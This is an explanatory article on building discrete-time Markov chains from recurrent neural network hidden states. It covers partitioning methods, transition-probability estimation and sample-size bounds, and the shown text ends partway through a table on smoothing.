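# Building Discrete-Time Markov Chains from the Hidden States of Recurrent Neural Networks

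## What are a recurrent network's hidden state and a Markov chain, and why turn one into the other?

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence, such as the words of a review or the sound frames of a recording, one element at a time. It carries a vector of real numbers, called its hidden state, from each step to the next. A discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC) is much simpler. It has a finite set of states and, for each state, fixed probabilities for which state comes next. Since the early 1990s, researchers have sorted the hidden states of trained networks into finitely many groups and recorded which group follows which. If they also record how often each move happens, the result is a Markov chain, often small enough to inspect by eye or analyze with software that computes probabilities.

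### The hidden state and the trace

Let x(1), x(2), ..., x(n) be the input sequence and h(t) the hidden state after t elements. The network starts from h(0), usually a vector of zeros, and applies the same function f at every step:

h(t+1) = f(h(t), x(t+1))

In the simplest networks, f multiplies the old hidden state by one matrix of trained weights and the new input by another, adds the two products, and applies a nonlinear function such as tanh to each entry of the sum. *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives this form and an output rule for classifiers. A third matrix turns the hidden state into a score for each label, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest score. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) and gated recurrent units (GRUs) add trained gates that control how much of the old state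 is kept at each step, because in simple networks the error signal used in training tends to vanish or explode over long sequences. An LSTM also carries a second vector, its cell state, so the equation holds for it only if h stands for both vectors together.

The trace of an input sequence is the list h(0), h(1), ..., h(n). The same input always gives the same trace because f is deterministic.

Take as a running example a network that receives a string of 0s and 1s and reports, after each digit, whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Suppose its hidden state has just two entries, and the output is "odd" whenever the first entry exceeds 0.5. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1 the trace might be (the numbers are invented)

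(0, 0) → (0.91, 0.14) → (0.88, 0.17) → (0.12, 0.09) → (0.93, 0.12)

The ideal finite model of this task has two states, even and odd. A 1 switches between them and a 0 changes nothing. The vectors (0.91, 0.14) and (0.88, 0.17) differ, and longer strings will produce many more such variants, but they all represent the same state of the task. Building a finite model means dividing the space of hidden states into non-overlapping regions (a partition) and treating each region as a single abstract state. Here, one cut at 0.5 on the first entry is enough. For larger networks, the usual choices are a grid over the few directions in which the hidden states vary most, or k-means clustering.

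All of this assumes that nearby hidden states have similar futures. There is some ground for this assumption, but *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, describes a complication. Networks usually begin training with small random weights, and each step on the same input symbol then multiplies the distance between two hidden states by at most a constant C < 1. Two input sequences that end in the same r symbols therefore lead to hidden states no farther apart than C^r times the width of the state space, whatever came before. This means hidden states cluster by recent input before the network has learned anything, so clusters alone are not evidence of what training achieved. For the odd-or-even network, for example, the strings 1000000 and 0000000 share their last six digits but need opposite answers. Adding enough 0s to the end of both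 brings their hidden states arbitrarily close in an untrained network of this kind, so training has to undo the shrinking.

### What makes a chain Markov

A DTMC with N states has an N-by-N table of numbers called the transition matrix, P. The entry P(i, j) is the probability that a chain now in state i will be in state j one step later. No entry is negative, and each row sums to 1. The definition also includes a starting state, or a probability for each possible starting state. For a network, *DeepStellar* (Du, Xie et al., 2019) uses the regions of the partition as states and sets P(i, j) to the share of observed departures from region i that arrive in region j.

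The Markov property is the requirement that the current state alone fixes the odds of the next one:

Pr(next state is j | current state is i, and any earlier states) = P(i, j)

The two-state model in the running example satisfies this if each input digit is independently a 1 with probability p. At each step, the chain switches between even and odd with probability p and stays in its current state with probability 1−p.

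Whether the Markov property holds depends on the inputs as much as on the network. If the same network reads the alternating string 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., its states run odd, odd, even, even, odd, odd, even, even. Counting the transitions over a long string gives one half for every entry of P, but the state before the current one determines the next one. A chain with those entries would often produce three evens in a row, which the network never does on this input.

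### Putting the inputs back

In the odd-or-even chain, p describes the strings, not the network. The matrix records a move from even to odd but not that a 1 caused it. A Markov decision process (MDP) keeps this information by having a separate probability distribution over the next state for each pair of a state and an input. *Deep Cruiser* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2018) uses this model for speech recognition networks, leaving out the costs that the general definition of an MDP includes. A probabilistic finite automaton (PFA) also labels every move with a symbol, but it assigns joint probabilities to the symbol and the next state.

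| Model | Moves out of the state "even" | What sums to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | on a 0, to even with probability 1; on a 1, to odd with probability 1 | the moves for one state and one input |
| PFA | a 0 and even, probability 1−p; a 1 and odd, probability p | all moves out of one state |
| DTMC | to even, probability 1−p; to odd, probability p | all moves out of one state |

(Dong and colleagues, who extract PFAs, print a different condition, in which the probabilities sum to 1 over the symbols for each pair of states. This looks like a slip, since their extraction algorithm makes all the moves out of a state sum to 1.)

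Multiplying the MDP's entries by the input probabilities gives the PFA, and summing the PFA's entries over the symbols gives the DTMC. The DTMC can't be converted back without the inputs. With p = 1/2, every entry of its matrix is 1/2, the same as for a fair coin, so the matrix doesn't show that the network was keeping track of anything.

In the running example, every transition probability in the MDP is 0 or 1 because the two regions match the task exactly. Fractions appear when a region mixes hidden states that behave differently. If the cut had put some "even" vectors in with the "odd" ones, the same digit read in the same region would sometimes lead to one region and sometimes to the other. A DTMC's probabilities combine this effect with the variation in the inputs, so a 0.3 in its matrix may come from either.

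### Why a finite model is worth having

A hidden state with 64 entries, each a 32-bit number, has 2^2048 possible values. Most never occur, but according to Du and colleagues, even the hidden states and traces that the training data produce are often too many to handle directly.

An obvious alternative is to unroll the network, making one copy of f for each input element and stacking the copies as layers, and then apply existing methods for feed-forward networks. The odd-or-even network then has four layers for a string of four digits and 400 layers for a string of 400. In their 2018 work, Du and colleagues object that unrolling makes test coverage awkward to calculate. Coverage for feed-forward networks is typically the share of neurons that a test set activates, but the number of neurons in an unrolled network varies with the length of the input. In their 2019 paper, they add that a given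 layer of an image classifier has a fixed role in extracting features, whereas the tenth layer of an unrolled network may have quite different roles for two different inputs, so an unrolling that suits one input may not suit another. Very long inputs also make the unrolled network unmanageably large.

The finite chain has the same states however long the input is. A tester can count how many of the abstract states and moves a test set reaches, then search for inputs that reach the rest. A tester can also compare two inputs by the states they pass through. Du and colleagues divide the number of abstract states that two traces share by the number that at least one of them visits, and do the same for moves. For recordings of "This book is about science" and "This book is about literature", the scores were 0.71 for states and 0.64 for moves. When plotted, the two traces differed clearly in the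 later part, where the sentences differ.

Other questions need the matrix. Multiply P by itself n times and the entries of the result are the probabilities of getting from one state to another in exactly n steps. For the odd-or-even chain, starting from even, the probability of being in the odd state after n digits works out at

(1 − (1 − 2p)^n) / 2

With p = 0.1 and n = 5, this probability is about 0.336. To get the same figure from the network, we would have to run it on all 32 five-digit strings and add up the probabilities of those it labels odd. For fifty digits, there are about 10^15 strings. Model checkers, which are programs that answer such questions automatically, can also handle much larger chains. Their answers are true of the chain, but they apply to the network only to the extent that the two agree. On a long enough string, a trained network's hidden state may drift into the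 wrong region, and a two-state chain cannot represent that error.

### From extracted automata to extracted chains

The early models did not include probabilities. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, extracted deterministic finite automata, which have exactly one next state for each state and input symbol. They credit the method to a 1992 paper by Giles and colleagues. It builds on a 1989 conclusion by Cleeremans and colleagues that clusters of hidden activations can represent the states of the automaton that generated the training strings. The extraction method divides the range of each hidden neuron into q equal intervals, which splits the hidden space into regions. Starting from the initial hidden state, it tries every input symbol, records which region the network enters, and repeats the process from there until it finds no new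 regions. In Omlin and Giles's worked example, with two neurons and q = 3, the search needed only six of the nine regions to describe a network that accepts strings without three 0s in a row.

When several hidden states fall into one region, the search continues only from the first one it reaches. This makes the automaton deterministic, even if other hidden states in the region behave differently.

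Omlin and Giles tested the result on 25 networks with eight hidden neurons, trained on 1,000 strings labelled by a randomly generated ten-state automaton. On random strings of length 1,000, the networks misclassified 4.59% on average, while the smallest extracted automata that fitted all the training strings misclassified 0.02%. The automata's higher accuracy helps if the aim is to recover the rule behind the data, but a faithful description of the network would have reproduced its mistakes. The two error rates imply that automaton and network disagreed on at least roughly 4.5% of these strings. The share of inputs on which the extracted model and the network give the same output is usually called fidelity, and high accuracy on the task does not guarantee it.

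Kolen (1993) objected in *Fool's Gold* that these methods can produce illusory finite-state descriptions. Some networks are so sensitive to their starting state that two hidden states in the same region soon diverge, so an observer who sees only the regions will infer a finite-state machine that the network does not implement.

Researchers turned to probabilistic models for data that no deterministic rule could fit. In *Extracting stochastic machines from recurrent neural networks trained on complex symbolic sequences*, Tino and Vojtek (1997) trained a network on a single long sequence with positive entropy, meaning that its past never fully determines its next symbol. They extracted stochastic machines, which are finite models with probabilities on their moves, from the trained network. They then generated new sequences with both the network and the machines and compared the sequences' entropy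 spectra, which summarise how likely the possible strings are. Tino and Vojtek (1998) later published a journal article under the same title.

Two decades later, the approach reached large speech networks through software testing. Du, Xie and colleagues built their abstract states the same way in their 2018 and 2019 papers, but used them in an MDP in the first and a DTMC in the second. This changed what they could measure. Two of the five coverage criteria from 2018 concern the inputs seen at each state, and in 2019 they replaced these two with criteria weighted by how often the network visits a state or makes a transition. They also tested a wider range of networks in 2019, covering four systems for speech recognition and image classification.

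Dong and colleagues turned to probabilistic models because they were dissatisfied with deterministic automata. They cite earlier extractions on real sentiment-analysis tasks whose fidelity was only about 70% even on the training data, and they note that a deterministic automaton can label a review positive or negative, while the network often gives a probability. Their method uses the clusters of hidden states as an alphabet rather than as the states of the model. Each trace becomes a string of cluster names, and a separate learning algorithm builds a PFA from those strings by merging histories with similar continuations. Unlike a state in a DTMC built directly on the clusters, a state in this PFA can represent more of the past than the latest cluster.

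*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) extends the same idea from recurrent networks to transformers, the architecture of today's large language models. It leaves the trained network unchanged and checks the extracted states against random processes whose true dynamics are known. This check wasn't possible for the speech networks of 2018 and 2019, because nobody knows the true states of a speech recogniser.

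## How is the hidden-state space divided into a finite number of states?

A good partition depends on where a network's hidden states fall, so most methods begin by collecting them. In DeepStellar, Du and colleagues run the trained network on its training inputs, record the hidden vector after each element, and pool the vectors. They then use principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce the vectors to fewer dimensions, and divide the reduced space into regions. Finally, they replace each vector in each input's sequence with the name of its region.

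A film review in the work of Dong and colleagues gives an idea of the result. Without its stop words it reads "film rival live fine little amuse-bouche keep appetite whetted". With two regions, named 0 and 1, its trace becomes

s, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, P

The symbol s is reserved for the initial vector, and P stands for the label "positive". The network moves from region 1 to region 0 when it reads "fine" and stays there.

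The pool of hidden vectors can be very large. For DeepSpeech 0.1.1, Mozilla's open-source speech recogniser, Du and colleagues used 193,284 recordings, and each hidden vector had 4,096 entries of 64 bits. Their finest partition produced 38.3 million different moves between regions, so the pool held at least that many vectors, which would take up at least 1.25 terabytes. Their server had 196 gigabytes of memory. For the speech models, they fitted PCA on a random 20% of the vectors and used the same projection for all later analysis. For two image classifiers with 128-entry vectors, they fitted it on the whole pool.

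### Projecting onto the main directions

PCA finds the directions in which the pooled vectors vary most. Let μ be the mean of the vectors and S their covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and how each pair of entries varies together. The first principal component, v(1), is the direction of unit length along which the variance is largest. The second, v(2), has the largest variance among directions at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of S, and the eigenvalue λ(d) that belongs to v(d) is the variance along it. Keeping k components replaces a hidden vector h with k numbers:

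z(d) = v(d) · (h − μ), for d = 1, ..., k

The share of the variance that survives is the sum of the first k eigenvalues divided by the sum of all of them.

The five vectors in the odd-or-even trace, for example, have mean (0.568, 0.104). Their first component is roughly (0.993, 0.120), which nearly coincides with the axis of the first entry, and it carries 99.5% of the variance. Projecting onto it turns the trace into

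−0.58 → 0.34 → 0.32 → −0.45 → 0.36

The "even" vectors are now negative numbers and the "odd" ones positive, so one number per step is enough to tell them apart. However, PCA doesn't use the network's output, and a direction with little variance can still affect that output.

Omlin and Giles's method divides each neuron's range into intervals without a projection, so eight neurons with three intervals each give 3^8 = 6,561 regions. With 128 neurons, even cutting each range in half gives 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38 regions. Language models have longer vectors. *LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) builds Markov chains from the outputs of a language model's layers. For Llama-7b, which has 32 layers of 4,096 entries, it reports 131,072 numbers for a single token (a word or piece of a word).

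### Cutting the components into a grid

A grid (k, m) divides each of the k components into m equal intervals, which makes m^k cells. Let lb(d) and ub(d) be the smallest and largest values of component d. The formula in DeepStellar for interval i, with i running from 0 to m − 1, is

e(d, i) = [lb(d) + i × (ub(d) − lb(d))/m, lb(d) + (i + 1) × (ub(d) − lb(d))/m]

Two vectors are in the same abstract state if they fall in the same interval on every component. To find the interval for a value z, subtract the lower bound, divide by the width of an interval, and round down:

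i = floor( m × (z − lb(d)) / (ub(d) − lb(d)) )

Suppose the hidden state has two components, each ranging from −1 to 1, and each range is divided into m = 4 intervals of width 0.5. For the vector (0.3, −0.7), the first index is floor(1.3/0.5) = floor(2.6) = 2 and the second is floor(0.3/0.5) = floor(0.6) = 0, so the vector belongs to cell (2, 0), one of 16 cells.

The formula as printed includes both ends of each interval, so the value 0 in this example lies in both interval 1 and interval 2, but the cells of a partition can't overlap. The usual fix is to make each interval half-open, including its lower end but not its upper end, which matches rounding down. The upper bound then has no cell, because a value of exactly 1 has index 4 and the last interval is number 3. This problem will arise if the bounds come from the pool, because for each component, at least one training vector has a value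 equal to the upper bound. Including both ends of the last interval solves it.

New inputs can also produce vectors outside the bounds. A value of 1.2 has index 4, and −1.1 has index −1. Clipping assigns every such value to the nearest edge cell, here 3 or 0, but it merges unfamiliar vectors with familiar ones. Another option is to keep the outside index as a new abstract state, but the chain then has no transition probabilities out of that state because no training trace left it. The same problem can occur inside the bounds when a vector lands in a cell that the training data never reached.

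Du and colleagues use such cells in testing. They define the distance between two cells as the number of grid steps between them, summed over the components, so (2, 0) and (0, 3) are five steps apart. They note that the definition also applies beyond the bounds. A test set can then receive credit for reaching unvisited cells within n steps of a visited one. These cells were hard to reach. For one of the image classifiers, a test set with 10,000 adversarial images (images with slight changes meant to cause errors) reached only 1.5% of the unvisited cells within three steps. Because this is a percentage of cells, it doesn't show how many hidden vectors fell outside the visited cells.

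The formula can put the cuts in awkward places for two reasons. First, the bounds depend on extreme values. In the example above, a single training vector with a first component of 3 would double the width of every interval on that component, and the unchanged vector (0.3, −0.7) would move to cell (1, 0).

The other is that every component gets the same number of intervals, however little it varies. For the odd-or-even network, a grid with k = 1 and m = 2 cuts the projected trace at −0.11 and labels it 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, which matches even, odd, odd, even, odd exactly. Keeping the second component as well, with m still 2, produces

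(0, 0) → (1, 0) → (1, 1) → (0, 1) → (1, 0)

The second component carries 0.5% of the variance, yet it splits both "even" and "odd" in two. A larger k therefore preserves more detail, but it also gives minor directions as much influence on the partition as major ones.

### k-means

The k-means method starts from a chosen number of regions, K, and places their boundaries according to the data. Each region has a centre c(j), and the aim is to choose the centres and the assignment of vectors to them so as to minimise the total squared distance:

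J = Σ over clusters j of Σ over vectors h in cluster j of ‖h − c(j)‖²

Zhang and Wiklicky (2026), in *Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation*, set out the usual procedure. It begins with K random centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the centres stop moving. Neither step can increase J, because the nearest centre gives the smallest squared distance for a single vector and the mean gives the smallest total for a cluster. (The objective in the paper by Dong and colleagues also multiplies each cluster's sum by the number of vectors in it. That would penalise large clusters more heavily, and the standard procedure doesn't minimise it.)

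The procedure always converges, but the result depends on the starting centres. For example, four vectors might lie at the corners of a rectangle, (0, 0), (0, 1), (4, 0) and (4, 1), with K = 2. The best solution pairs the two on the left and the two on the right, with J = 1. But if the centres start at (2, 0) and (2, 1), the bottom two vectors are assigned to one centre and the top two to the other. Each centre is already the mean of its pair, so the procedure stops at once, with J = 16. The common precaution is to run the procedure from several random starts and keep the result with the lowest J. Two runs on the same network can still produce different abstract states, and therefore different chains, whereas a grid with given bounds is always the same.

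Once the centres are fixed, a new vector h belongs to

state(h) = the j for which ‖h − c(j)‖² is smallest

The boundary between two neighbouring regions is flat and lies halfway between their centres. The regions cover the entire space, so every vector can be assigned to one, even a vector far from everything in the training data.

On the odd-or-even trace, k-means with K = 2 puts its centres at about (0.06, 0.05) and (0.91, 0.14) and separates even from odd correctly. The second component hardly affects the outcome because its differences are small and squaring makes them smaller. A grid that cuts each component's own range into m parts removes this difference in scale.

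### Gaussian mixtures and self-organising maps

k-means compares distances to the centres and takes no account of how widely each cluster spreads. A Gaussian mixture model does. It describes the pooled vectors as a weighted sum of K bell-shaped distributions, or components, where component j has a mean μ(j), a covariance matrix Σ(j) that sets its width and orientation, and a weight w(j). The weights sum to 1. The probability that a vector h belongs to component j is

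r(j, h) = w(j) N(h; μ(j), Σ(j)) / Σ over i of w(i) N(h; μ(i), Σ(i))

where N is the Gaussian density. The fitting procedure alternates much as in k-means. It computes these probabilities for every vector and then re-estimates each component's mean, covariance and weight, with every vector counting in proportion to its probability. Zhang and Wiklicky call this soft clustering, since a vector can belong partly to several clusters. A Markov chain with one definite state per step needs a partition, so each vector has to go to its most probable component.

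A mixture model can assign a vector to a different cluster than the nearest-centre rule would. Suppose one component has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, another has mean 4 and standard deviation 2, and their weights are equal. A value of 1.5 is closer to 0 than to 4, so k-means with centres at 0 and 4 would put it in the first cluster. The mixture gives it a 91% probability of belonging to the second, because 1.5 is three standard deviations from the first mean and only 1.25 from the second. A value of −3 also goes to the second component, so the wide component's region lies on both sides of the narrow one's. For the same reason, outliers tend to go to the widest component.

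*DeepSeer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a tool for debugging text classifiers, projects the hidden vectors onto 20 principal components and fits a mixture of 40 Gaussians, using the default settings of the library scikit-learn for everything else. By default, scikit-learn gives each Gaussian a full covariance matrix, so the mixture has 9,239 free parameters. Without the projection, it would have about 1.3 million for the 256-entry hidden vectors in the paper's user study.

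Wang and colleagues built on DeepStellar but replaced its grid with a mixture model. In a grid, a new hidden vector can fall outside the intervals and produce an unknown state, and the number of cells, m^k for m intervals in each of k components, grows too fast for a diagram that people have to read. With their 20 components, even two intervals each would give 1,048,576 cells. They chose 40 states because agreement between the abstract model and the network levelled off at about that number. On test data, the abstract model and the network made the same prediction for 99.88% of inputs in a toxic-comment task, 97.04% in an insincere-question task, and 85.59% in a task with four news topics. The toxic-comment figure is less impressive than it looks, since about 92% of the training comments had the same label. Wang and colleagues did not report the same test for a grid, so the figures support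 40-state mixtures but don't show that a grid would have done worse.

A self-organising map is a variant of k-means in which the centres are also nodes of a fixed, usually two-dimensional, lattice. For each training vector h, the method finds the nearest centre, number j*, and then moves every centre a little towards h:

c(j) ← c(j) + η × g(j, j*) × (h − c(j))

The learning rate η shrinks during training. The factor g is largest for the winning centre and falls off with distance from it on the lattice. If g is zero for every centre but the winner, the method is a form of k-means that processes one vector at a time. Otherwise, neighbouring nodes end up with similar centres, so the finished map shows which abstract states are alike. Each hidden state is assigned to the abstract state with the nearest centre. As with grid cells, the distance between two abstract states can be counted in steps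 on the lattice, although the map can fold if the hidden states don't lie near a two-dimensional surface.

### Grids or clusters?

The table compares the four methods after a projection onto k components. K is the number of clusters, and a pass is one run through the pooled vectors.

| | Grid | k-means | Gaussian mixture | Self-organising map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work for each vector | k divisions, once | about K × k multiplications per pass | about K × k² multiplications per pass | about K × k multiplications per pass, plus moving the neighbours |
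| Regions without training vectors | common | normally none | possible | possible |
| A vector far from the training data | a new cell, or an edge cell after clipping | the nearest centre | the most probable component | the nearest centre |
| Changing the number of states | change m or k; no new fit | any K; new fit | any K; new fit | any lattice; new fit |

A program needs to store only the cells that some trace has visited, so empty cells add little overhead in practice. For the LSTM image classifier in DeepStellar, traces visited 632 of the 1,000 cells in the (3, 10) grid.

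Whether an unknown state is a fault depends on what the chain is for. In a diagram of a network's behaviour, such a state is a nuisance because it has no meaning and no outgoing transitions. But a tester looking for unusual behaviour may want to know that the network has entered a new region of the hidden-state space. A cluster label alone would hide this, though the distance to the nearest cluster centre, or a mixture model's density at the new vector, can serve as a warning once someone chooses a threshold.

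Proponents of clustering and of grids both claim that their method makes granularity easy to adjust. Dong and colleagues point out that the number of clusters directly sets the level of abstraction, and they search for a number that makes the extracted model as accurate as the user asks. Du and colleagues cite the flexibility of k, the number of components, and m, the number of intervals per component. Both claims can hold because the methods are adjustable in different ways. Clustering can produce exactly 40 states, while a grid on three components has 27 cells for m = 3, 64 for m = 4 and 125 for m = 5. But doubling m halves every interval, so each old cell is a union of new ones, and the transition counts for the coarser chain are sums of those for the finer one. Adding a cluster doesn't generally preserve the old states in this way, since a k-means run with 41 centres may share no boundary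 with a run that had 40.

The sharper disagreement is about computation. Du and colleagues argue that the state spaces of networks for real speech and language tasks are too large for k-means, and that intervals need less computation. But *A Quantitative Analysis Framework for Recurrent Neural Network*, a shorter paper by Du, Xie and colleagues on the same tool, includes grids on the original dimensions among the methods that scale badly, and attributes the reduction in computation to PCA. This weakens the case against clusters, because k-means can use PCA too. For the 38.3 million speech vectors and 600 centres, one pass of k-means over all 4,096 entries takes about 9 × 10^13 multiplications. After a projection onto three components, it takes about 7 × 10^10, nearly 1,400 times fewer.

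The computation that clustering requires is a poor reason to rule it out for chains with a few dozen or a few hundred states, but it becomes a serious objection for very fine partitions. DeepStellar's finest grid for the same recogniser, with k = 6 and m = 40, has 15.8 million occupied cells. Comparing every vector with that many cluster centres would take more than 10^15 multiplications per pass, whereas the grid needs six divisions per vector whatever m is.

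Dong and colleagues prefer clustering because, they say, interval methods divide the range of hidden values arbitrarily. They cite earlier studies which found that hidden states form natural clusters and that clustering works well in practice, and they apply k-means to the hidden vectors without a PCA step. Their criticism is fair about where the cuts fall. A grid's cuts depend only on the extreme values and on m, so one can run through the middle of a dense group of vectors, while k-means tends to put its boundaries in any gaps between groups. If the vectors are evenly spread, however, k-means still has to divide them, and the position of the boundaries depends on K and the starting centres. Natural clusters also don't necessarily correspond to the states of the task, since Tiňo and colleagues showed that hidden states cluster by recent input even in an untrained network.

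Few papers compare grids and clusters directly. Zhang and Wiklicky analyse both within a single theory, probabilistic abstract interpretation, which follows a probability distribution over all possible inputs through the layers of a network. They regard a grid as a special kind of clustering. Placing a centre in the middle of every cell and assigning each vector to its nearest centre produces the same partition as the grid. Vectors beyond the bounds go to the edge cells, as they do under clipping. The methods therefore differ in how they choose the centres.

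Zhang and Wiklicky conclude that clusters suit a wider range of circumstances than grids, but they support this only with small worked examples. One example has two clusters, each with probability 1/2, and assumes their centres are at (11/18, 29/18) and (25/18, 43/18) instead of computing them. A layer that maps (x, y) to (2x − y, y) moves the centres to (−7/18, 29/18) and (7/18, 43/18) and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The calculation applies the layer only to the centres, so each cluster moves as a whole. A chain built from traces follows individual vectors, so vectors that start in the same region can move to different regions.

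*LUNA* tests both kinds of partition on real language models, but with very different settings. For grids, Song and colleagues keep 3, 5 or 10 principal components and cut each into 5, 10 or 15 intervals, which gives from 125 to about 5.8 × 10^11 possible cells. For k-means and Gaussian mixtures, they keep 512, 1,024 or 2,048 components and use 200, 400 or 600 clusters. The grid versions can also combine up to three successive steps into one state. A difference in performance between the two groups could therefore come from the projection, the number of states or the added history as easily as from the shape of the regions. To isolate the effect of the partition, both methods would need the same projected vectors, and the number of clusters would need to match the number of occupied grid cells.

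## How are the transition probabilities estimated, and how accurate are they?

Once every hidden state has the name of its region, the transition matrix comes from counting. Let n(i, j) be the number of recorded moves from abstract state i to abstract state j, and n(i) the number of moves from i to anywhere, including back to i. The estimate is

P̂(i, j) = n(i, j) / n(i)

Du and colleagues illustrate this with three traces on a grid of four cells, numbered here from 0 to 3. Every recorded move from state 0 leads to state 1. The moves from state 1 are divided equally among all four states, and every move from state 3 leads back to state 3.

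| From | to 0 | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | no exits | no exits | no exits | no exits |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

(Their printed formula counts a set of pairs of hidden states, and a set contains each pair only once. But every string that begins with a 1 takes the odd-or-even network through exactly the same first move, and the estimate should count that move once for each string.)

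### Why use the ratio of counts?

The ratio is the maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning that no other matrix makes the recorded sequence more probable. The lecture notes *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Markov Chains* (2008) derive this from the probability of a sequence under a matrix P:

L(P) = Pr(first state) × Π over i, j of P(i, j)^n(i, j)

Its logarithm is easier to maximise:

log L(P) = log Pr(first state) + Σ over i, j of n(i, j) log P(i, j)

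Raising any P(i, j) with a positive count increases this sum, so it has a maximum only because each row must add up to 1. With a Lagrange multiplier λ(i) for each row, the condition for a maximum is n(i, j)/P(i, j) = λ(i). The probabilities in a row are therefore proportional to the counts, and since they add up to 1, λ(i) equals n(i).

Suppose the traces in the four-state example contain each of the four transitions out of state 1 once. Equal probabilities give them a likelihood of (1/4)^4, or about 0.0039. Raising one probability to 0.4 and lowering the other three to 0.2 reduces it to 0.0032.

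If the data come from a Markov chain that can get from any state to any other, the estimates converge on the true transition probabilities as the sequence grows. Otherwise, each estimate is still the share of departures from state i that went to state j, but it may average over histories that make a move to j more or less likely.

### Where sequences start and stop

Training data normally consist of many sequences. Zwiernik's *Markov Chain Monte Carlo (MCMC)* treats them as independent and counts first states separately from transitions within sequences. The estimated probability of starting in a state is the share of sequences that start there. If every trace includes the same initial vector h(0), the region containing h(0) has starting probability 1. If the traces begin after the first input, the starting probabilities depend on that input.

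*Markovian Circuit Tracing* states explicitly that no move should be counted across the boundary between two sequences. For example, the odd-or-even network passes through the states even, odd, odd on the string 1, 0, and through even, odd, even on the string 1, 1. The network moves from "odd" once to "odd" and once to "even", so each move has an estimated probability of 1/2. Joining the sequences end to end would add a false move from "odd" to "even" and raise the estimated probability of that move to 2/3.

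The end of a sequence causes a different problem. In the four-state example, a trace ends in state 2, so that state has no outgoing transitions and its row can't add up to 1, although Du and colleagues' definition requires it to. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) describes the same problem for a chain built from a single trace.

One remedy is to fill the empty row with equal probabilities. *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains* (Bazille, Genest and colleagues, 2020) does this for states that no trace visited, where it is harmless because the estimated chain can't reach them. But the chain here can reach state 2. If it stops there, the probability of ever getting from state 0 to state 3 is 1/2. Giving state 2 a 1/4 probability of moving to each state raises this to 1.

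Adding explicit end states is safer. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) does this for agents, programs in which a language model plans and uses tools. Each completed run ends in a success or failure state that the chain never leaves, and the move into that state counts as an exit. A run cut off before its outcome contributes only its recorded moves. For a network that classifies reviews, the end states could be "positive" and "negative".

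End states would also correct state 3 in the example, where the chain appears to stay forever only because the formula ignores the trace's end. Song and colleagues use the number of such sink states as one measure of a chain's quality, since sinks may indicate a bias towards certain responses, but a sink may also just be a state where short recordings stopped.

When a chain has end states, some of its probabilities match the recorded data automatically. Bazille and colleagues prove that, in a chain estimated from counts, the probability of reaching a failure state before returning to the start equals the share of recorded traces that did so. Likewise, a review chain built from unsmoothed counts ends in "positive" with a probability equal to the share of recorded reviews that did. This follows because arrivals and departures balance at each state, and it holds even if the process isn't Markov.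 Agreement on this figure is therefore no evidence that the chain describes the network well.

### How many exits are enough?

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of a large sampling error:

Pr(|P̂(i, j) − P(i, j)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2 n(i) ε²)

To keep this chance below δ, n(i) must be at least ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, this is ln(40)/0.005 ≈ 737.8, so 738 exits are needed. At the same confidence, an error of at most 0.01 requires 18,445 exits, because the required number is proportional to 1/ε².

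Increasing the confidence requires far fewer additional exits than increasing the precision. A chain with 40 states has 1,600 transition probabilities. Dividing δ by 1,600 makes the chance that any of them is off by more than 0.05 at most 5%, and raises the requirement only to 2,214 exits from each state. Bazille and colleagues use a sharper bound that depends on the estimate itself. With this bound, about 342 exits are enough for the original precision of 0.05 when a single probability is estimated at 0.1 or 0.9.

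These figures apply to each state separately, so the rarest state determines how much data the whole chain needs. If the network spends 0.1% of its steps in that state, collecting 2,214 exits takes about 2.2 million steps. Very fine grids leave many states with only a few exits. Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019) prove in *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains* that the amount of data needed from one long sequence must depend on the long-run share of the rarest state. It also depends on the chain's spectral gap, which measures how quickly the effect of the starting state fades.

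Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the exits from a state are a fixed number of independent draws with the same probabilities. In a true Markov chain, the draws are independent, but their number in a sequence of fixed length is random and depends on earlier steps. *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path* (2017) therefore uses Freedman's inequality, which allows for this dependence.

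Hidden states of real networks may depart further from the independence assumption because neighbouring frames of a recording share a speaker and often a sound. Suppose 100 recordings each contribute ten exits from a state, and the ten exits within each recording always agree. Applying the formula to all 1,000 exits gives an error of at most 0.043 with 95% confidence, but there are only 100 independent observations, so the bound should be 0.136. Pooling the counts also assumes that the probabilities stay the same throughout a sequence.

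A bootstrap over whole sequences allows for dependence within each sequence. It draws complete sequences at random with replacement, re-estimates the transition probabilities from their counts, and repeats this many times. The spread of the estimates gives an interval for each probability. The sequences must still be independent of one another.

Small errors in transition probabilities can have large effects. Bazille and colleagues consider a state from which the chain moves to each of two end states with probability τ and otherwise stays where it is. The chain has a 1/2 chance of finishing in each end state. Suppose τ is 0.01, but the two probabilities are estimated as 0.005 and 0.015. Each error is only 0.005, a tenth of the tolerance used above, yet the estimated chance of finishing in the first end state falls to 1/4.

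### Transitions never seen

Counting gives probability 0 to every transition that the traces didn't contain. Additive smoothing, also called Laplace smoothing, avoids this by adding a constant α to the count of each of k possible successors:

P̂(i, j) = (n(i, j) + α) / (n(i) + kα)

The effect depends on both α and k. Suppose a chain has 40 states and all 20 recorded exits from one state led to the same successor.

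| Method | Transition seen 20 times | A transition never seen |
|---|---|---|
| Counts alone | 1 | 0 |
| α = 0.01, all 40 states possible | 0.981 | 0.0005 |
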